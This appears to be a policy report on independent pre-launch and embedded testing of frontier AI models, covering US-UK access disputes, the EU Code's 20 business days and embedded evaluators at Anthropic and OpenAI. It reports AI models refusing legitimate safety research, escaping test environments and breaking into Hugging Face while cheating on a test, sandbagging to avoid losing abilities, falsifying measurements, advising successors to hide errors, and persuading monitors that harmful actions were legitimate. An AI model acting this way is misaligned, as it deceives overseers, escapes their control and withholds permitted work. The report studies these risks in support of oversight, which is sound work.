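Going second has some advantages. The model may be closer to its final form by then, and if the American testers shared their findings, the British could start with the weak points. The 2024 agreement between the two institutes provided for such sharing. But the order classifies the new benchmarking process and places the developers' models under nondisclosure rules, so American agencies may not be free to share much.

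If computing capacity is the only obstacle, letting both governments test at once is better than a queue. In the earlier example of 1,368 agent runs under a shared rate limit, one tester needs 1.9 days and two testers sharing the limit need about 3.8. Each team loses roughly two days, far less than the ten days the British would lose to a modest head start. Reading transcripts and debugging use little or none of the developer's capacity, so both teams can do this work at the same time without slowing each other down.

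British testers could also work after launch, when they no longer face a deadline. Ticong objects that they would then miss the period when the company can still change its safeguards before anyone uses the model. The launch of Mythos 5.1 also didn't give the British any access to it. UK AISI could presumably have tested Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but that model blocks much of the cybersecurity and biology work the institute most wants to examine.

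### Security and secrecy

The senior official quoted by Politico said the White House wanted to review the models first and make sure that American systems were secure before partners received access. This makes sense for a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Each flaw such a model can find is dangerous until somebody repairs it, and a few weeks' head start helps the people who run hospitals and power grids. The June order also told officials to set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

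The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, expects the government to use its national security powers again to make sure that AI releases put Americans' security first. On this view, a very capable hacking model is something like a weapon, and a government wouldn't normally let a foreign agency examine one before its own people had.

This is a good argument for controlling the wider release, but a weaker one for keeping out UK AISI. The institute's staff are few and vetted, and when they work through an API, the model stays on the company's computers. Their tests also help defenders by showing them what to prepare for. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, theft from the companies' own computers is a bigger danger than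 UK AISI's access.

Supporters of the White House policy have one good piece of evidence from UK AISI's own tests of Mythos 5. Agents in those tests reached a real open-source project because the institute had given them internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls had contributed. But American testers can make the same mistake, and agents also broke into outside organisations during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own evaluations in 2026. The episode is a reason for stricter containment wherever the tests take place.

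### Independent and international checking

The case for giving British testers early access starts from the fact that most countries will use these models but few can test them. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* argues that governments don't want to rely on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, and security experts cited it widely. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A classified American finding, however accurate, could not have had the same effect abroad.

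Secrecy also drew complaints inside the United States. By September the administration had a security framework for AI that it declined to publish. Organisations on the left and the right asked it to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In August, senators had requested the public standards that officials use to decide when a model is risky enough to justify limiting foreigners' or customers' access. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) argued that clear rules would strengthen national security, because companies would still have an incentive to build trusted American models and the government could still act quickly against real threats.

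Independent testers also notice different problems. UK AISI found that Claude was refusing legitimate safety research, which Anthropic's staff had not reported despite using the model for months. Two governments with separate tests are less likely to miss the same problem, and a company would find it harder to dismiss one that both had found. UK AISI also says that a state institute can draw on secret intelligence about threats in designing its tests, but American agencies can too.

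Regular access also helps a tester keep its tests hard enough. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute ran the test. A team several months behind the newest models would find it even harder to judge what to build next.

Early access to American models serves the British government's own aims of hosting a testing industry and leading talks on international standards. The government also says little about which models UK AISI tests and when, so outsiders can't easily tell how much testing takes place. Even so, a British institute that publishes some of its findings gives other countries more information than an American process that publishes none.

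The strongest American argument for testing first is that it allows a head start on repairs. British testers could preserve that head start while testing alongside the Americans if they kept their findings confidential for a few weeks. Making them wait makes more sense if the US government doesn't trust UK AISI to protect the models, or wants the advantage of seeing them first. The anonymous official's other stated reason, that "they're American companies", suggests that the second motive played some part.

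The dispute may also focus on too late a stage. The America First Policy Institute points out that companies use their best models internally for months before outsiders learn they exist, and that foreign employees may use them during that time despite controls on the released versions. UK AISI, on the opposite side of the argument, reached a related conclusion in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing the models. AISI published it on 12 October, the day Narayan announced that AISI had access to the latest models.

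## Rules and standards that set a minimum testing time

UK AISI can test a model only for as long as its developer, and lately the White House, will allow. Most of the large developers have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is more definite. The code's wording falls short of setting a minimum time for outside testing, although people often cite its phrase "at least 20 business days" as one.

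### What the 20 business days apply to

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, hosts the English text of the Safety and Security chapter in its *AI Act Documents*. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones on the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The people who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter.

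Appendix 3.4 requires the developer to provide the teams that evaluate such a model with access, information, time, and resources such as computing power and staff. The time must be enough to design or adapt an evaluation, debug it, run it and analyse the results, given the risk in question and how new the method is. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" only as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods.

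Under the Code, the 20 days are a benchmark that a developer may depart from with good reason, although Charnock and colleagues treat them as a minimum requirement. A developer that gives testers 12 days can still comply if it can show that 12 days were enough for the risk and method in question.

The appendix applies to the developer's own evaluation teams. Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to outside evaluators, who must also get adequate time. Neither appendix specifies when the 20 days begin. Designing the tests counts towards them, and testers can do much of that before they have the model. On a generous reading, two weeks of preparation followed by two weeks of access would count as the 20 business days. The work must come before launch, because the developer must finish a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market.

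Appendix 3.4 also affects automated testing, because the computing budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and the developer must provide engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the scores. A developer that offered 20 days on a crowded endpoint with tight usage limits would find it hard to argue that it had met these terms.

### When a developer may skip outside testing

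Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. The developer also must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

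GPT-4.5 might have qualified if the Code had existed in February 2025, because it mostly scored below o1, which was already public. That seems sensible. The weakness is that the developer runs the benchmarks and makes the comparison itself, and it can't know about a difference until someone looks for it, as with the refusals UK AISI noticed in the Claude 4.5 models.

The other exception covers a developer that can't find qualified evaluators despite looking early, for example through a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days. The developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

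Outside testers also have rights after launch. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the developer must give an adequate number of them free access to the released model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must not retaliate against testers who act in good faith, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. These rights let testers work without a launch deadline, but only once the public has the model too.

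### How binding the Code is

Developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

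According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission concentrates on whether companies that sign the Code follow it. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory may withdraw at any time but must still comply with the Act.

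It is less clear whether the Act itself requires outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says it does for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Industry lobbyists argued during the drafting that the Act allows either internal or external testing. If they are right, a company could leave the Code and defend a launch using only its own tests.

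The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

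So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set, on safety, security and independent outside evaluations, went to about ten companies, Virkkunen said, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She warned that fierce competition could lead companies to release products they had not tested enough, and said that evaluating such advanced models requires enough time. Along with the questions, the Commission sent the companies guidance on how to conduct an outside evaluation. If that guidance includes a number of days,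 it would matter more than the example in the Code, but its contents do not appear to be public.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped their test environments. It was still reviewing the answers to the first set. Virkkunen told journalists that formal investigations were possible.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a dispute over whether the Act covers such incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model broke out and affected the European market. The dispute also matters for outside testing, because if the exemption is broad, the AI Office can ask what testing a company did before a launch but has little say over a model that the company's staff have been using for months.

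The AI Office should at least learn how much time testers had. By launch, each developer must send it a report on the model that describes the access and other resources given to outside evaluators and attaches any available reports from them. But if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The interim version must explain why the developer went ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it can omit the description of their access. The AI Office might therefore not learn until three weeks after launch that testers had only three days. The public might never learn this, since developers need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

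Martino Lena makes the more basic objection that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that they made these decisions. The 20-day example has this weakness. An official who sees that testing lasted 12 days also needs to know who decided that 12 were enough, and why.

### AEF-1 and the American state laws

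The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025) sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires that testers have enough technical access to assess what they are evaluating. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends giving testers the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the developer's own test results, and information about training and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If ordinary users will be able to fine-tune the model, testers should be able to fine-tune it too.

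AEF-1, as quoted by miclchen, states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially novel. This is weaker than the Code in one respect, because it describes what testers tend to need without promising it to them. AEF-1 is a private standard with no legal force, so it has an effect only when a developer agrees to follow it or a tester refuses to work on lesser terms. Its number matches the Code's, but the two figures may not be independent.

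American state law has focused on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess its risks. It does not require any period of access for evaluators, and a developer could comply by reporting that none took part. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and does not guarantee testers any time before launch.

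### Three levels of access

The Code requires "appropriate" access without defining it for each case. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to help define the term, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and control over safety filters | Basic facts about training data, the system prompt and the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
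| 2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks its words | How the developer ran its own tests, settings used in the product | 20 business days or more | Significant jumps in ability |
| 3 | Activations, gradients (the signals that guide training) and custom training methods | Full internal reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or launches that depend on the result |

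They match the levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and methods more innovative than that. They think developers could provide the second level now. A developer can also mix levels, for example by offering deep access to the model but little information about its training data.

The levels pair time with depth because methods that work on a model's internals are more experimental, and a tester given hundreds of pages of internal reports needs time to read them. Yet the levels differ far more in depth than in time. The first two both start at 20 business days, and the third adds an unspecified amount.

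The first level is also inconsistent. Charnock and colleagues say it gives testers too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed runs, but elsewhere they argue that 20 business days are enough for both. They may have meant the row to cover both current practice and the Code's benchmark. If so, it would be clearer as two levels, one for the week or two that testers usually get and one for 20 days of black-box work.

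### Counting the business days

Three launches have published dates that allow a count of testing days. The count below includes the day of first access if it was a weekday and excludes launch day. The dates come from miclchen's table.

| Model and tester | First access | Launch | Weekdays in each week | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR | Thursday 10 July 2025 | Thursday 7 August 2025 | 2 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 3 | 20 |
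| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI | Monday 22 September 2025 | Monday 29 September 2025 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research | Saturday 24 January 2026 | Thursday 5 February 2026 | 5 + 3 | 8 |

The totals measure lead time, so they overstate the time testers had to work. METR sent OpenAI its interim results on 1 August, after 16 business days with the GPT-5 checkpoint, and the number of days it spent running tests is not public. Apollo has indicated that it had less time with Opus 4.6 than the dates suggest. The Code's 20 days are for designing, debugging, running and analysing tests. The Code does not list writing the report or waiting for the company to approve it, so a lead time of exactly 20 days falls short of the benchmark unless the tester did some of the preparation beforehand.

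Even so, the short windows for the two Claude models don't prove that Anthropic broke the Code. The Code gives its figure for testing time only as an example, and other outside testers may have had longer. The AI Office had also said it would treat companies as acting in good faith if they couldn't implement everything immediately after signing. All three launches came before the Commission could enforce the rules. Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had for only ten business days, is a better test because Anthropic released it seven weeks after enforcement began.

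### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to choose which of five ranges covered the longest period of continuous access that any outside evaluator had before a launch. It published answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) in July. Its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) combines later survey answers with published documents.

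| Developer | July 2025 answer | Later 2025 answer | Limit on testers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2 weeks | More than 2 and up to 3 weeks, for GPT-5 | Above the public limit, but capped |
| Google DeepMind | None published | More than 3 and up to 5 weeks, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Above the public limit, but capped |
| xAI | No outside testing | More than 5 weeks, for Grok-4 | Above the public limit, but capped |
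| Zhipu AI | More than 3 weeks | No duration given, for GLM-4.6 | None |
| Anthropic | None published | No duration given, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated |

The later document has no information about outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

According to OpenAI, no outside evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access, but METR's lead time for GPT-5 was four weeks. Either METR's access ended before launch, or OpenAI counted only the period of active testing. Google gave a range that is more precise than the "number of weeks" in its technical reports, but the range includes four weeks, so it doesn't settle whether any tester had 20 business days.

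xAI's answer is the most surprising, since the company had reported no outside testing at all in July. More than five weeks is over 25 business days. If the answer is accurate, it contradicts Charnock and colleagues' statement that no frontier company appears to have given testers more than 20. They were relying on public information, though, and xAI did not name its testers, so nobody outside can ask them. Google didn't name its testers either.

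The question also favours the companies because it covers only the longest period. A developer could give one organisation six weeks and nine others three days each, and truthfully choose the top range. Two more lines on the form would have covered the shortest and median periods.

### Would a fixed minimum help?

The best reason for a fixed minimum is that testers would no longer have to negotiate testing time with a company whose goodwill they need to get access to its next model. A minimum would also help a company that wants to test for longer but fears that a rival will launch first, since the rival would have to wait too. This second benefit depends on which launches the rule covers. A European minimum would cover only models offered in Europe, so a company could launch in America after a week of testing and in Europe three weeks later.

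But models keep changing, so testers may spend 20 days on a version that nobody releases. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings more generally can become misleading within days or weeks as the model or the software around it changes. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to conduct another review after a new release or a serious incident.

Giving testers successive checkpoints would be less disruptive for a developer than freezing the model for four weeks. Testers could build their scaffold and do the elicitation on an early version, then use the last week to repeat a fixed set of tests on the final one. Suppose the set has 228 tasks and the team runs each task once on each version. The standard error on the difference between the two scores is then at most about 4.7 percentage points. A jump of 16 points, like the one in o1-preview's score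 on high-school hacking challenges, would be obvious. A rise of five points could easily be chance, and a change in how the model behaves might not affect the score at all. Testers therefore also need time for open-ended testing in the final week, and a rule that extends the window if the versions differ a lot.

Access to early checkpoints also answers much of the complaint about delay, because a minimum testing time delays a launch only if the developer has no testable version 20 business days beforehand. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it 30 weekdays later, on 7 April, so a full 20-day window would have fit without moving the date. The developer would still have to spend staff time on the testers and accept the security risk of sharing an unfinished model. A minimum would delay a model that goes from training to launch in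 two weeks, which matters in an industry where rivals sometimes release models a day apart. But the company itself would also have had little time to study such a model.

A single minimum testing time suits minor updates badly. Four weeks of testing for a small bug fix would waste the time of a few specialist organisations that could be testing more dangerous models. The Code deals with this through an exception for similarly safe models, and AEF-1 limits its sentence on testing time to novel systems. A more flexible minimum would scale with the gain in capability. It might be a few days for a model that scores no higher than its predecessor, ten business days for a modest gain, and 20 or more for a large one.

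Somebody has to measure the jump in capability before anyone knows how long testing should take. UK AISI's tiers of testing offer a way around this, but only if the launch date can move. The comparison also needs a fixed baseline, such as the last model that outsiders tested in full. If a developer releases five updates that each add three points to a benchmark, and compares each with the one before, no single update looks large, even though the fifth scores 15 points above the original model.

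Finally, testers can waste 20 days or lose them through no fault of their own. In the earlier example of a shared rate limit, ten teams using one token allowance needed ten times as long as a team that had it to itself. A legal minimum of 20 business days would be the same for both arrangements. A tester may also spend the first week waiting for the developer to answer questions, or arrive without finished tasks and spend the time writing them.

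Testing time still matters, but there seem to be better ways to measure it than calendar days. A rule could count only the days on which the tester has a working model, the agreed versions and enough capacity to run its planned tests. The count would pause while the API is down, and some of the counted days would have to come after any major change to the checkpoint. Testers would need to have their tasks ready before the count starts. A developer would then gain nothing by opening an account early and leaving the tester unable to use it.

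## Embedded evaluators in late 2026: testing that does not wait for a launch

A rule that gave testers 20 good days before every launch would still tie their work to the launch. METR objected to that link in a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. In its *Updates* list, METR summarizes the essay as arguing that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer for months with access close to that of an employee.

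### Is a launch test too late?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough: harm can arise while a company is still using the model internally, the risk depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

As an example of the risks of internal use, Apollo describes a misaligned model that sets up copies of itself inside the company without permission or tries to corrupt its successor's training. It also cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo is clearly right about the timing, since a test just before launch can't prevent a break-in months earlier.

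Some unwanted behaviours also develop during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo and OpenAI have found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. A test of the finished model can detect such behaviour if it survives training, but someone has to compare checkpoints to learn when it appeared and what encouraged it.

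This argument is much weaker for misuse by the public. A stranger can't get help with a virus from an unreleased model unless somebody steals the weights, so shortly before launch is about the right time to test. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and produced useful findings on this kind of misuse.

The best evidence that practices matter comes from two short visits. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar results. A model is more dangerous in a company whose monitors have such vulnerabilities, and testers could not find them by sending prompts through an API. METR also had about three weeks with o3 and GPT-5, so these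 discoveries depended more on the kind of access than on the amount of time.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results, and this awareness was part of the reason Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6.

Embedding the testers doesn't solve this by itself. An embedded team that ran the same artificial scenarios would see the same good behaviour, and even Anthropic, with full access, could not remove all of Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. The team learns more from records of ordinary work, where there was no test to recognise, though a model may still suspect that somebody monitors that work.

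### What launch tests still catch

Apollo's title overstates the case by calling embedded evaluators "necessary" for meaningful testing, because Apollo's own launch tests have produced meaningful findings without them. For example, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a model that would give auditors falsified measurements to avoid breaking regulations, break explicit promises not to use a forbidden tool, and deliberately underperform to keep its abilities from being removed.

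A launch test is less useful when it finds nothing. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its work, summarises a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the older models used for comparison. That helps rule out a sudden deterioration, but both it and the older models may share a fault that the tests don't reveal.

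One option between a single test at launch and a permanent team is to test at intervals through a model's life. AISI has suggested doing this when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds something like web search or fine-tuning, and when outsiders invent a new way to get more out of existing models. A test before launch can't anticipate all of these. But the first trigger depends on the developer telling someone the benchmark score, so outsiders would still need some view of what happens inside the company.

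### METR's periodic risk reports

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than individual models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a launch was approaching. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chain of thought, and to non-public information such as how they used those models themselves.

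METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised its evidence into means (the harmful actions that internal agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt would get past the company's safeguards). Besides its own tests, METR used information from the companies, published research and the findings of an embedded red-teaming exercise.

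METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states as a main conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR published the report in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. METR had identified internal agents as a present danger without waiting for them to become products, though this was not a prediction of the break-in.

Each company got a private report. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which relays METR's posts, the companies could decide which non-public evidence of theirs METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR was in a weaker position a month later with GPT-5.6 Sol, when it needed OpenAI's approval for its text.

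Periodic exercises also leave gaps. METR lists a second round from August to October, so the July break-in fell between the two rounds. If METR's later estimate that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed is right, the six months between the starts of the two rounds now bring about as much change as a year used to. METR can partly fill the gap with launch tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, OpenAI updated its answers to key questions from the first exercise, so METR didn't have to start again.

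No joint findings from the second round seem to be public yet. But METR published several separate reports on Anthropic and OpenAI in October and early November that cover much of the same period.

### Anthropic lets in six people from METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would show the material to outsiders and let them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

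The team has six members. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. A tester who can ask around may hear about a problem that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire.

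春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese news editor, reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's access excludes customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege and details of model architecture (the internal design of Anthropic's models). Anthropic reasons that evaluators, who also work with its competitors, might leak the design by accident, and that the design seldom matters for assessing risk. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit internal approval.

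Anthropic also requires METR to keep the team's work separate from other METR staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic has reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require it to remove certain categories of information, such as confidential intellectual property, and makes the final decision about what falls into those categories. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can still describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.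 It can also tell the public how much access it actually had.

METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. On the lowest, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish. On the middle tier, the evaluator sees more and has publication rights similar to METR's.

Even the more limited arrangements can involve a lot of material. In July, SecureBio published a pilot review that Anthropic could have blocked or redacted. Anthropic supplied an unedited risk report and 110 further pages for the review, then answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very small but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons, and that the risk for novel weapons was low, with considerable uncertainty.

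### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation requires.

| Evaluator | Task | Length | Publication |
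|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Not given | Not given |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
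| Goodfire | The internals of models in training, to help monitor and debug them | Not given | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

"Not given" means that neither ITPro nor thezvi, who both quote the announcement at length, mentions it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of the four embedded evaluations for which a team size is public. Like METR at Anthropic, Apollo will send six people. They will work roughly 500 person-days over four months, about ten times the 50 person-days that five people work in ten business days. Their questions come from a list in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026). Apollo argued there that, to continue safely, a developer must be able to say with confidence that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it,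 that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal it.

A normal launch test checks only the claim about strong tests, and sometimes the one about reasoning. To check the other two, Apollo needs training data, records of what developers changed during training, and the behaviour that internal monitors have flagged. OpenAI has agreed to provide these for selected models and periods.

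OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering. The same rule applies to redactions. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and it calls this right to discuss the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

The rules on conversations are tighter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee's private warning could therefore help Apollo decide what to investigate, but if no document supports it, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

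Under its agreement, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It can sample checkpoints, read recorded attempts at tasks and examine what the monitors flagged. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitors, but not on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence release decisions.

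### What the first inside work found

The first published results come from Anthropic. On 20 October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The reviewers did not yet have the new access. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of 15 July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. One benchmark was supposed to indicate whether a model could evade internal monitoring, but it missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Real incidents had since involved such tactics.

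The non-public version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. These led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker and some routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had left out and have someone attack its monitoring system from end to end.

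On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi, its central estimate was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. thezvi also reports that adding recent unreleased models to the data raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

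This can be consistent with Anthropic's statement six weeks earlier, at the launch of Opus 5.5, that its measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is less than a doubling.

The inside work also led to a disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, went further and thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" by the time of the November study.

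Readers can't check much of this for themselves. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions include an analysis of what might slow AI research down. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

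For this study Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced for the embedded team, probably because the work had begun months before the new terms. Still, it is odd that Anthropic removed so much from the November study when it removed nothing from the October review, which it could have blocked. The subject probably mattered more than the contract, because a rival can learn more from a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up research than from criticism of its monitors. Heavy redaction could happen again under the new terms, which allow Anthropic to redact confidential intellectual property.

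### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside large banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models became more capable. Others in the article were more positive, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

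Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they can answer some questions from a sample. Suppose they read 3,000 of a company's internal agent runs, drawn at random, and find no sabotage. By the rule of three, the true rate of sabotage is probably below 0.1%, whether the company had 100,000 runs or ten million. At ten minutes a run, six people could read the sample in about two weeks, and software could help.

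The calculation works only if the evaluators draw the sample themselves from complete records. It is also much less reassuring about rare events. In ten million runs, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 10,000 cases of sabotage, and one might be enough to do serious harm. A small team can therefore estimate how common a problem is, but it needs good leads from monitors or employees to find a rare one, which makes the freedom to talk to staff more valuable than it may seem.

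### The pledge and the pilots

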